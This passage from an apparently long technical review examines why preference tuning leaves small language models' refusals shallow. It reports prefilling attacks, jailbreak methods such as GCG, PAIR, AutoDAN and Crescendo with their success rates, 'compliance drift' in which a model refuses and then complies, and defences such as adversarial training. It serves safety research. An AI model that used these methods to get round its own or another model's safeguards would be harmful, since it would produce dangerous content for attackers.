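Their first experiment tested how much an answer's opening words affect the rest of it. They gave the base models 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a public benchmark. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started each answer with "I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, the same two openings cut the rate from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%. Text that refuses and then helps anyway is rare, so even a base model seldom continues a refusal that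 way. Training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening phrases more common. The chat versions do rely on such phrases. In response to these requests, 96.1% of the Llama model's answers began with one of two phrases, and 96.7% of Gemma's began with a single phrase.

The second experiment compared each chat model with its base model token by token. Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 to write a harmful answer to each request. They then gave both versions the request and the first part of that answer, and compared their predictions for the next token at every position $k$. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

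$$D_k = \sum_{t} \pi_{\text{chat}}(t \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(t \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(t \mid x, h_{<k})},$$

where $x$ is the request, $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to position $k$, and the sum covers every possible next token $t$. It is zero when the two models make the same prediction.

For example, suppose only two next tokens are possible, one that refuses and one that complies. If the base model gives the refusing token a 10% probability and the chat model gives it 99%, the divergence is about 2.2 nats. If the chat model gives it 5% instead, the divergence is about 0.02 nats.

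In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

This measurement is only suggestive. The gap between any two related models may shrink as an answer goes on, because the text so far narrows down what can come next. And, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, KL divergence doesn't show whether a difference makes the model safer.

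Their prefilling test is more direct. Prefilling means writing the first tokens of the model's answer for it. With no prefilled text, the Llama chat model's ASR was close to zero. It rose to 42.1% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled and to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

Qi and colleagues think the training data explains why tuning teaches surface refusal. People who write example answers for SFT don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers that the model itself produces, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the harmful opening that would be penalized. The usual DPO pair has a similar gap because the chosen answer refuses from its first word.

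Llama 2's chat model went through both SFT and preference tuning, so comparing it with the base model can't show which stage made the change shallow. Zhao and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by tuning finished chat models with several different losses and measuring how far each result diverged from its starting model. DPO mainly changed the first few tokens. SFT spread the change more evenly when its examples included refusals that came after the start of a harmful answer.

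### What the DPO loss leaves open

Zhao and colleagues also argue that the DPO loss itself is badly suited to teaching refusals. They treat each possible answer as a single option with a raw score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability. Raising one answer's logit makes that answer more likely and every other answer less likely. If $s$ stands for the logit, the DPO gradient described earlier moves the model in the direction

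$$\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla s(\text{chosen}) - \nabla s(\text{rejected})\big],$$

leaving out the constant factor $\beta$.

Their first objection is that the weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ shrinks too early. In the earlier worked example, the refusal gained 5 nats on the harmful answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, that lead cuts the weight from 0.5 to about 0.08, so the pair then does little to make the refusal more likely, even if the whole lead came from pushing the harmful answer down. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.38. The problem is real, but its size depends heavily on $\beta$, which developers choose.

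Their second objection concerns answers that are in neither half of the pair. SFT on a refusal moves the model in the direction

$$\nabla s(\text{refusal}) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla s(y)\big],$$

where the second term is an average over all the answers $y$ that the model might give. Subtracting it pushes down every other answer a little. In DPO this term appears once for each answer in the pair and cancels out. If changes to the weights happen to raise the logit of some third answer, nothing in the loss corrects for it, and both the refusal and the harmful answer can lose probability to it.

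The loss gives little information about this. In the same example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the refusal gained 2 nats, the harmful answer lost 3 and the loss came to 0.47. If the refusal instead loses 1 nat and the harmful answer loses 6, the margin is $0.1 \times (-1 - (-6)) = 0.5$ and the loss is again 0.47, but the refusal is about 37% as likely as when training began.

Suppose the refusal starts with a probability of 30%, the harmful answer with 20% and all other replies with 50%. After the second kind of training, the refusal falls to 11%, the harmful answer falls to 0.05% and the other replies rise to about 89%. The training statistics would look as good as before, but whether the model has become safer depends on what those other replies are. They could be differently worded refusals, garbled text or other harmful answers.

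Zhao and colleagues found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of the safe training answers when they followed a harmful opening. Yet ASR also fell, so at least some of the lost probability must have gone to other text that the judge accepted as safe. A drop in the probability of one particular refusal is therefore a reason to test a model more carefully, but it doesn't prove that the model refuses less often.

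### Harmful answers that a single reply doesn't reveal

Most ASR tests record one answer per prompt, often with greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token. A model that narrowly prefers to refuse then gets the same score as one that would almost never comply. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, set out to measure the difference. They define the harmful reachability of a prompt $x$ as

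$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y \,:\, J(x,y)=1} \pi(y \mid x).$$

The sum covers every possible $L$-token answer $y$ that a judge $J$ labels harmful, so $H_L$ is the chance that a randomly sampled answer of that length is harmful.

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{35}$ sequences of just eight tokens. Kapoor and colleagues estimate it with a tree:

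- Starting from the prompt, they keep the most probable next tokens until these cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two.
- They repeat this from each token they kept, to a depth of eight tokens, which gives at most 256 endings.
- A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judges each ending, and they add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

Suppose a refusing first token has a probability of 65% and a compliant one 30%, and the tree drops the other 5%. If harmful endings make up 80% of the probability after the compliant token and 2% after the refusing one, the estimated probability of a harmful response is $0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.65 \times 0.02$, or about 0.25. Greedy decoding would produce a refusal, so the attack would count as a failure. The estimate treats the dropped branches as harmless, so it is too low if any of them are harmful.

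Kapoor and colleagues tested four chat models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection of harmful requests. They sent each request on its own and inside 18 fixed jailbreak templates. Under greedy decoding, all four models had an ASR of 0% on the requests sent without a template.

| | Reachability, plain request | ASR, any of 18 templates | Reachability, worst of 18 templates |
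|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

The Mistral result fits the surface-refusal view best. The model never gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding, but it had about a one-in-five chance of starting one when sampled. The other three models don't show this on plain requests, where their reachability was at most 0.4%. Qwen2.5 1.5B, the only small model among them, refused those requests fairly firmly but failed when a template disguised them. It failed to recognise the requests in their new form, which is a different problem from Mistral's.

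The template ASR is also a very demanding standard for a model, because it counts a request as a successful attack if any template ever produced a harmful answer. In the sampling part of the study, the researchers drew 100 answers to each of the 18 templates for a subset of 30 requests. The Llama score of 76.7% equals 23 out of 30, so the column probably comes from that subset, with 1,800 chances per request. If a judge wrongly labelled one safe answer in a thousand as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, about 83% of requests would count as successes even if the model never produced a harmful answer. Such mistakes can't explain the Qwen results, where reachability was around 0.9, but they could account for part of the Llama figure.

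Reachability predicted how often the models gave harmful answers when they answered at length. Across the 540 combinations of request and template, its rank correlation with the share of harmful sampled answers ranged from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B, and was 0.72 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each request, the template with the highest reachability succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as one picked at random.

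But eight tokens are only enough for an opening, so the measure mostly captures whether the model starts to comply. Kapoor and colleagues also used reachability to guide TAP, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and drops the less promising versions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the guided search found at least one working prompt in 58.3% of runs, about the same as the usual version, which relies on a judge. When they also used reachability to pick the final prompt, success fell to 24.1%, probably because many compliant openings don't lead to a fully harmful answer.

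The study compares finished models with one another rather than the same model before and after preference tuning, so it can't show that tuning left the harmful answers accessible. Running the same measurement on checkpoints from before and after tuning could detect a refusal that had become firmer, even if ASR was zero both times.

### Whether refusals depend on reasoning

Another version of the argument concerns how a model decides to refuse. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models react to superficial signs of harm without working out why a request is harmful, so a disguise that removes those signs also prevents the refusal.

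The researchers tested this by damaging the models' ability to reason. They trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text. One set was trained to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions, and another to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The second task was far easier, with nearly 100% accuracy in every layer. The researchers then switched off the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose classifiers had scored best on the common-sense task.

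| | Common-sense accuracy, before → after | Safe answers to harmful requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100.0% |

The models still refused harmful requests after damage that made them much worse at common-sense questions, and this held for a model in the small range. But the requests came from ordinary datasets and weren't disguised with jailbreaks. A model may not need reasoning to recognise a plainly worded harmful request, so the test doesn't show that disguised requests work because of poor reasoning.

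The choice of heads is another weakness, because the common-sense classifiers performed at about chance in the first 11 layers. Picking the best of them may have been nearly the same as picking heads at random. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen heads would show whether the selected heads had any special role in reasoning.

Better general reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues tested Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model trained for step-by-step reasoning, and found an average ASR of 47.2% across direct and disguised requests. They take this to mean that a model has to learn to reason specifically about safety.

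### Whether the recipe is at fault

The best reply to the surface-refusal case comes from the researchers who make it. In each of three studies, they made a model harder to jailbreak by changing the training data or the loss. If shallow refusal comes from the usual training method, it isn't an argument against preference tuning itself.

Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model further, using 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained it to refuse right after the request, and the other half, to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They call these safety recovery examples, and mixed them with ordinary instructions to protect the model's other abilities.

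With five prefilled tokens, ASR dropped from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 it dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%. These attacks are close to what the model was trained on, but the improvement also carried over to GCG, a gradient-guided search for nonsense triggers of the kind that Meade and colleagues used, where ASR on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Against an attack that varies the sampling settings until a harmful answer appears, ASR on HEx-PHI fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 49.5. These results came from SFT with no preference pairs, so they support the idea that the position of refusals in the data matters but don't show that DPO could teach the same thing.

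Zhao and colleagues combined such examples with a new loss, which they call DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal):

$$-\log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is SFT on a refusal that follows the start of a harmful answer $h$. The second lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. Keeping the two terms separate avoids a problem in DPO, where lowering the probability of the harmful answer weakens the push towards the refusal. A second version, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to tokens that matter for the refusal, such as "cannot" after a harmful opening. These are the tokens that a DPO-tuned model makes much more likely than the reference model does, so W-DOOR still relies on DPO.

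The group trained two finished chat models, Gemma 2 2B, which is in the small range, and Llama 3 8B. The training set had 400 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer, and 400 ordinary instructions. The results for Gemma are below, in percentages.

| | Original | SFT | DPO | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, prefilling | 34.6 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ASR, GCG | 19.0 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
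| ASR, AutoDAN | 9.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| ASR, multi-turn | 55.4 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 52.5 | 34.7 |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 53.6 | 51.3 | 47.8 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| XSTest refusals | 42.2 | 40.0 | 43.8 | 40.7 | 44.0 |

AutoDAN searches for readable jailbreak text. The multi-turn attack builds up to the harmful request over several messages. HellaSwag tests common-sense reasoning. The SFT column includes refusals after harmful openings, as in the recovery examples.

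DPO did worst of the four methods on prefilling, and the gap was wider on Llama, where it left ASR at 21.0%, compared with 7.1% for SFT and 3.4% for W-DOOR. It also reduced Gemma's HellaSwag accuracy the most. But DPO cut Gemma's prefilling ASR by more than four-fifths, and it did slightly better than SFT on GCG and somewhat better on the multi-turn attack. The multi-turn set had only about 100 conversations per model, so the 6-point difference from SFT is about six conversations. The XSTest refusal rate was oddly high even before tuning, so the small changes in it are more informative than its level.

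These results are weaker evidence about GCG and AutoDAN than they look, because the researchers built both attacks against the original model and reused them on every tuned version. Meade and colleagues found that triggers transfer poorly between models, so some of the drop may come from using old triggers on new weights. The multi-turn conversations also contained replies from the original model, and an attacker who could react to the tuned model's replies might do better.

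DPO may also have been at a disadvantage because all its runs used $\beta = 0.5$, the setting at which its weight shrinks quickly. A lower value might have narrowed the gap, but it would have risked letting the model drift further from the reference model.

Hu and colleagues kept the DPO loss but applied it separately to the reasoning their models write out first and to the final answer. In about 15% of the failures they examined, the two parts disagreed, for instance when sound reasoning was followed by an unsafe answer. Standard DPO treats the whole text as one unit, so it can't single out the part that went wrong.

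Their method, AW-DPO, uses GPT-4o to score the reasoning and the final answer for harmfulness, each from 0 to 1. The loss for a pair is

$$w_{\text{reasoning}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + w_{\text{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}},$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the DPO loss over that part's tokens. Each weight is that part's share of the total difference in harmfulness between the chosen and rejected texts. Suppose that both parts of the chosen text score 0.1, while the rejected text scores 0.2 for its reasoning and 0.9 for its answer. The differences are 0.1 and 0.8, so the reasoning gets a weight of 0.11 and the answer 0.89, and training concentrates on the answer.

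The weights depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which is rather unstable. When the researchers reworded its instructions, its new scores for the final answer correlated with the old ones at 0.91, but its scores for the reasoning correlated at only 0.58.

SORRY-Bench includes each harmful request in plain form and in 20 variations, such as slang, persuasion, encryption and other languages. On this benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B had an average ASR of 1.83% with standard DPO and 0.81% with AW-DPO, using the same training data. Most of the difference came from encoded and encrypted requests, and the two methods tied at 1.82% on direct requests. Separating the two parts may help, but the evidence for a general advantage over DPO is weak.

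The more important result for small models is for standard DPO, which Hu and colleagues included as a baseline. They started from the Llama 3.2 3B base model, applied SFT with ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples, and then ran DPO on a public set of safety preferences. Average ASR on SORRY-Bench was 40.7% for the base model, 11.3% after SFT and 1.0% after DPO, so DPO cut the ASR that remained after SFT by about nine-tenths. AW-DPO, which started from a version with written-out reasoning, lowered ASR from 7.6% to 0.6%.

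This result is compatible with the surface-refusal view, because the SORRY-Bench variations change only the request, and the model still writes its own opening. Hu and colleagues tried a related manipulation on AW-DPO, adding a marker meant to make the 3-billion-parameter model skip its reasoning, and ASR rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%. But the marker doesn't start the model's response with several words of a harmful answer.

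Whether tuning causes over-refusal is also an open question. The researchers checked usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, on which DPO lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 1.4 points and AW-DPO lowered it by 3.1. A model could do well on that test and still refuse harmless requests that look suspicious. The source of the AW-DPO training prompts includes harmless lookalikes to address this problem, but the researchers used only the harmful prompts.

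Zhao and colleagues also added harmful openings to the DPO data, which gives the most direct evidence on whether the recipe is at fault. DPO with these openings resisted prefilling better than DPO without them, so part of the shallowness comes from the data, and a developer can reduce it while still using preference pairs. DPO gained less from the change than SFT did, which suggests that the DPO loss also causes some of the problem.

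## The case that ordinary preference tuning makes small models easier to jailbreak

The gains described so far came mostly from preference pairs written for safety, but developers of small models often use DPO to make answers more helpful. Critics say this weakens the refusals a model learned during SFT, so jailbreaks succeed more often. For models under 5 billion parameters, the main evidence is the survey by Wang and colleagues, due to appear at CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026.

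### Fifty-nine models and 12 attacks

The survey covers 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Each model got the same 70 harmful questions, five from each of 14 categories such as fraud, malware and health advice. A 13-billion-parameter classifier from the HarmBench project labelled every answer safe or unsafe. The researchers turned off random sampling, limited answers to 512 tokens and ran each experiment five times.

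The 12 attack methods need different levels of access:

- **Black-box:** direct requests; HumanJailbreaks, which puts the question into templates that people have written; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the question after reading the replies; PAP, which rewrites it as an attempt at persuasion; and Crescendo, a conversation that builds up to the question over several messages.
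- **Grey-box:** AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak text from existing templates, and SimpleAdaptive, which combines a long template with an ending found by random search.
- **White-box:** GCG, AutoPrompt, PEZ, GBDA and UAT, which all use gradients to search for a nonsense ending.

Direct requests count as one of the 12, so each model's average ASR combines 11 jailbreaks with one plain question.

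That average was above 40% for 36 of the models (61.0%), and direct requests alone succeeded more than half the time on 22 of them (37.3%). The averages ranged from 20.1% for Gemma 3 270M to 68.0% for StableLM 2 1.6B Chat. PAIR was the most effective method, with an ASR above 60% on most models. Across all models and attacks, questions about government decisions drew harmful answers 60.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for health questions. With only five questions per category, smaller gaps than this one are weak evidence of a real difference between categories.

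Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models for comparison. StableLM 2 12B gave harmful answers to 18.6% of direct requests, while the 1.6-billion-parameter chat version did so for 75.7%. For Qwen3, though, size made little difference against the full set of attacks. The 14B model had an average ASR of 40.6%, and the 4B model had 40.5%.

### Three models before and after DPO

The survey includes both the SFT checkpoint and the later DPO version of three models: MiniCPM-2B, from Tsinghua University and its partners, and two Danube models from H2O.ai. The table shows each model's ASR in percent before and after DPO.

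| Attack | MiniCPM-2B | Danube 1.8B | Danube2 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 18.6 → 45.7 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 41.4 → 51.4 |
| HumanJailbreaks | 36.0 → 54.3 | 39.1 → 53.4 | 38.9 → 58.0 |
| PAIR | 78.6 → 85.7 | 77.1 → 84.3 | 80.0 → 80.0 |
| PAP | 38.9 → 49.7 | 40.0 → 49.4 | 44.9 → 47.7 |
| AutoDAN | 78.6 → 82.9 | 58.6 → 65.7 | 68.6 → 64.3 |
| SimpleAdaptive | 65.7 → 80.0 | 38.6 → 70.0 | 35.7 → 67.1 |
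| GCG | 12.9 → 50.0 | 67.1 → 65.7 | 68.6 → 72.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 18.6 → 47.1 | 60.0 → 62.9 | 65.7 → 75.7 |
| PEZ | 44.0 → 70.6 | 57.1 → 61.7 | 57.1 → 67.1 |
| GBDA | 36.6 → 62.0 | 56.0 → 65.4 | 60.6 → 65.4 |
| UAT | 24.3 → 51.4 | 47.1 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 70.0 |
| Crescendo | 47.1 → 47.1 | 37.1 → 48.6 | 44.3 → 32.9 |
| **Average** | **41.7 → 60.5** | **53.3 → 62.7** | **55.7 → 62.7** |

ASR rose in 30 of the 36 comparisons, stayed level in two and fell in four. Two of the falls, for direct requests and GCG on the first Danube model, were each a difference of one question out of 70. The largest fall was 11 points, for Crescendo on Danube2.

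Wang and colleagues summarise this as a 10 to 40% higher ASR after DPO "in most cases". Their examples, such as the 27-point rise for direct requests on MiniCPM, show that they mean percentage points. This range overstates the typical effect in their table. Only half of the 36 comparisons show a rise of at least 10 points, and the averages rose by 19, 9 and 7 points. The largest rise was 37 points, for GCG on MiniCPM.

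Harmful answers still increase fairly consistently after DPO, and for MiniCPM the increase is large. When asked directly, it gave harmful answers to 13 of the 70 questions before DPO and 32 afterwards. But the 12 attacks all use the same 70 questions, and two of the three models come from one developer, so the 36 comparisons are much weaker evidence than 36 independent experiments would be.

### How helpfulness data could weaken refusals

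Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is preference data that rewards general helpfulness and has too little to do with safety. They think widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers in such data may make refusals less likely and reward the model for going along with the user. They also describe "compliance drift", in which a model tuned with DPO refuses a harmful request and then answers it.

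Ordinary preference tuning with the DPO loss could make a model easier to jailbreak, because general preference pairs can reward compliance with a harmful request and because nothing in the loss protects refusals outside the training set. In 2026, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that preference tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal.

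Compliance drift, in which an answer opens with a refusal but later complies, is harder to explain if DPO mainly made refusals less likely, because fewer answers should then open with one. Both effects could occur in the same model, but Wang and colleagues describe drift as frequent without saying how many answers showed it.

The developers' descriptions of their preference data support the suggestion. *MiniCPM* (2024), the developers' report on that model, lists UltraFeedback, a public set of answers rated by an AI model, as the main source of pairs. The developers added unpublished pairs of their own to improve code and mathematics. In *H2O-Danube-1.8B Technical Report*, Singer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) describe two rounds of DPO for the first Danube model. The first round used UltraFeedback and two other public sets, one general and one mathematical. The second used about 5,000 English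 pairs built from ranked answers in Oasst2, a public collection of conversations. None of these is a safety dataset, although some may contain a few harmful requests.

Other small models have had similar training. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports trying several public preference sets and choosing UltraFeedback because it gave the most consistent gains, which were in conversation, knowledge and mathematics. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model with very low-precision weights on a mixture of UltraFeedback and another general set, MagPie. If helpfulness data does weaken refusals, many small models could be affected, and a developer who picks a preference set by its benchmark gains wouldn't notice.

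Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is observational, because public models often differ in undisclosed training details. This limitation applies less to the first Danube model than to most. Singer and colleagues published the SFT checkpoint, the final DPO weights and the main training settings, so the change between the two versions can be attributed to the two rounds of DPO. It is still unclear which part of the recipe mattered. The same preference pairs with a lower learning rate or a different $\beta$ might have done less damage.

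The much larger change in MiniCPM might reflect its high learning rate as well as the content of its preference pairs. MiniCPM's developers used a rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate for SmolLM2 and 50 times the rate for BitNet. Singer and colleagues also used $10^{-5}$ in their first round, but they trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), which usually needs a higher rate. This explanation is only a guess, because batch size and the amount of data also affect how much tuning changes a model.

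DPO alone doesn't make a small model easy to jailbreak. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B both went through DPO, and their average ASRs of 27.5% and 29.1% were among the lowest in the survey. Both developers did much more safety work than H2O.ai describes for Danube. But the larger Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models did worse on some safety tests after DPO on mostly general preference pairs, much as the Danube and MiniCPM models did.

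### When incapacity looks like safety

A low ASR can mean that a model refused, or that it didn't understand what the attacker wanted. Such misunderstanding is common among small models, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret. These five models from the survey show the difference (ASR in percent).

| Model | Direct request | AutoDAN | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobiLlama 0.5B | 52.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
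| SmolLM2 135M | 47.1 | 0.0 | 24.3 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 44.3 | 61.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1 | 10.0 | 48.6 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 14.3 | 4.3 | 54.3 |

AutoDAN almost never worked on MobiLlama or Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini also refused most direct requests, so its resistance to AutoDAN is probably real. But MobiLlama answered more than half of the same questions when asked directly. An attacker has no reason to use AutoDAN on such a model, and AutoDAN's 0% success rate on MobiLlama is not evidence of good safety training.

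The two SmolLM2 models show the same pattern within one family. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gave slightly fewer harmful answers to direct requests than the 135-million-parameter one, but AutoDAN worked on it 61.4% of the time and never worked on the smaller model. The larger model could follow a long, elaborate prompt that the smaller one couldn't.

To check this explanation, Wang and colleagues had another language model rate each answer's relevance to the harmful question from 1 to 3. The model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks had the lowest relevance scores. Their scores also fell the most between direct requests and jailbreaks, as one would expect if the models had lost track of the question.

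Translation has a similar effect. StableLM 2 1.6B Chat gave harmful answers to 75.7% of direct requests in English, 2.9% in Bengali and none in Swahili. Large models are often easier to jailbreak in languages with little training data, because their safety training covers those languages poorly, but a small model may be unable to write a coherent answer in them.

One of the defences in the survey seems to work by confusing the model. It splits the words of a prompt into unusual pieces before the model processes them, which disrupts nonsense triggers and brought ASR down to around 20% for most attacks. In one example, MobiLlama 1B answered a question about "identity theft" as if it were about how to "identify the ft", and the answer was harmless and irrelevant. The defence would presumably garble some ordinary questions too.

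A model's lack of ability can also make it look more dangerous than it is. Some models gave answers that the classifier labelled harmful but that would have been nearly useless to an attacker, and ASR counts these the same as useful ones. For instance, when asked how to hurt someone, one TinyLlama model kept repeating a generic suggestion. Wang and colleagues measured the share of three-token sequences that were repeats in each answer labelled harmful. The average was about 86% for Dolly, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2023, and under 3% for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

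### Why more capable models can be easier to trick

Across the survey, model size had almost no relationship with average ASR. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures and runs from −1 to +1, was +0.11. Results for individual attacks show two opposite trends, so the weak overall correlation doesn't mean capability is irrelevant. In the table, a positive number means that models with more of the quality in the first column were easier to jailbreak. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the 65 correlations tested.

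| | Direct request | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.21 | +0.50* | +0.41* |
| Amount of pretraining data | −0.49* | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.71* | +0.55* | +0.54* |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.12 | +0.50* | +0.29 |

Models with higher MMLU scores were much better at refusing direct requests but more vulnerable to SimpleAdaptive and Crescendo, which both rely on the model keeping track of a long or gradual set-up. An average over many attacks combines these opposing trends, so it depends partly on how many attacks of each kind the tester included.

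Extending a model's context window can also make it easier to jailbreak. Microsoft released two versions of Phi-3-mini, with context windows of about 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The long-context version had an attack success rate 12 to 16 points higher under HumanJailbreaks, AutoDAN and Crescendo, and the same rate under SimpleAdaptive.

These correlations are less certain than a sample of 59 models would suggest, because many of the models are closely related and share much of their training. The survey includes seven versions of TinyLlama 1.1B and 12 Qwen models. More capable models also tend to be newer and to have had larger safety budgets, which could explain much of the result for direct requests. Still, the pattern within the SmolLM2 family suggests that differences between companies don't fully explain the positive correlations.

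### Whether DPO made the models better at following instructions

If better comprehension makes jailbreaks work, DPO could raise ASR without removing any refusals. General preference data rewards answers that do what the user asked. A model trained on it might follow instructions more faithfully, including those in a jailbreak template.

If DPO made jailbreaks easier by weakening refusals, direct requests should succeed more often, because even a weak model understands a plain question. If it did so by improving comprehension, the success rate should change little for direct requests and rise most for elaborate attacks.

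MiniCPM's results match the first prediction. After DPO, the model gave harmful answers to direct requests more than twice as often. Success rates for attacks that add a nonsense ending rose by similar amounts, while AutoDAN's rose by only 4 points and Crescendo's did not rise. Before DPO, GCG succeeded less often than a direct request (12.9% against 18.6%), so its 37-point rise is probably due more to the model answering harmful requests more readily than to the nonsense ending.

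The first Danube model looks more like the second case. Its ASR on direct requests went from 43 of the 70 questions to 42, while SimpleAdaptive's rose from 27 to 49. The ASRs of HumanJailbreaks and Crescendo also rose by more than 10 points each. The model may have had few refusals for DPO to wear down, since Singer and colleagues list only general and mathematical datasets for the SFT stage as well. But better comprehension can't explain all of the increases, because ASR also rose by 19 points for UAT, an attack that adds a nonsense ending to the request and should need little comprehension.

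Danube2 fits neither explanation well. The success rate rose by 10 points for direct requests and by 31 for SimpleAdaptive, but it fell for AutoDAN and Crescendo, which also use elaborate set-ups.

The survey has no IFEval scores for the six checkpoints, so it can't directly compare their instruction following before and after DPO. *MiniCPM* reports that DPO raised the model's MT-Bench score for conversation from 6.89 to 7.25 and slightly lowered its scores on other benchmarks. Although the model got better at conversation, its ASR rose most where comprehension should matter least.

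The knowledge scores are no substitute, because their large apparent gain from preference tuning probably includes the effect of SFT. Wang and colleagues list an MMLU score of 26.1 for the first Danube model after SFT and 33.5 after DPO, but the other benchmark scores they give for the SFT version match those that Singer and colleagues report for the base model.

Repetition rates don't suggest that the models became more fluent either. Among answers labelled harmful, the average rate stayed at about 13% for the first Danube model, fell from 8% to 7% for Danube2 and rose from 13% to 20% for MiniCPM. These figures leave out failed attacks, where an improvement in fluency or relevance would matter most. Relevance scores could supply the missing evidence, but the survey reports them by model family, without separating the versions with and without DPO.

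On this evidence, weaker refusals explain most of the change in MiniCPM, and better instruction following probably explains part of the change in the Danube models. Removing preference pairs that reward harmful compliance should help where refusals have weakened, but it would do little where instruction following has improved, because a model that gets better at following harmless instructions will also follow disguised harmful ones unless it learns to recognise them.

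### Training on attacks and on safety reasoning

Other results show that small models can learn to resist many of these attacks. Wang and colleagues applied R2D2, a form of adversarial training, to three of the more vulnerable models, with 500 million, 1.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. R2D2 trains a model to refuse prompts from a pool of attacks and updates the pool as the model changes. The researchers used SimpleAdaptive to generate the attacks.

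The average attack success rate across the three models fell from 58% to 10%. SimpleAdaptive stopped working, and AutoDAN and four of the gradient-based attacks almost never succeeded. PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time, down from 81% before the training, and PAP still succeeded 19% of the time, down from 50%. Crescendo's success rate stayed close to its original 43%, and it accounted for about a third of the remaining successes.

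The protection carried over to other long templates and to nonsense endings, but not to a conversation that approaches the harmful question gradually. R2D2 is a much more direct intervention than a round of DPO on a fixed dataset. The researchers tested the trained models only on harmful questions, so some of the improvement could come from the models becoming more likely to refuse anything that looks unusual.

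A second set of results comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from text written by a larger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned step-by-step reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its average ASR was 28.9%, and it began nearly all its reasoning about harmful questions by trying to work out an answer. Two other 1.5-billion-parameter models, STAR1-R1-Distill and RealSafe-R1, learned from the same family of teachers but with examples of reasoning about safety. Their average ASRs were 6.7% and 1.6%. Unless those low scores come from refusing nearly everything, a model this small can be hard to jailbreak with the survey's 12 methods.

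Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, took a similar approach with Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their method has two stages:

- A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model reads 10,000 harmful prompts along with a written safety policy, then reasons about each one and answers. The small model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy.
- The researchers find disguised prompts that the original small model answered harmfully, and they train the new model to reason about 1,500 of these. They also train it to respond immediately to 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones, so it doesn't waste time reasoning about every prompt.

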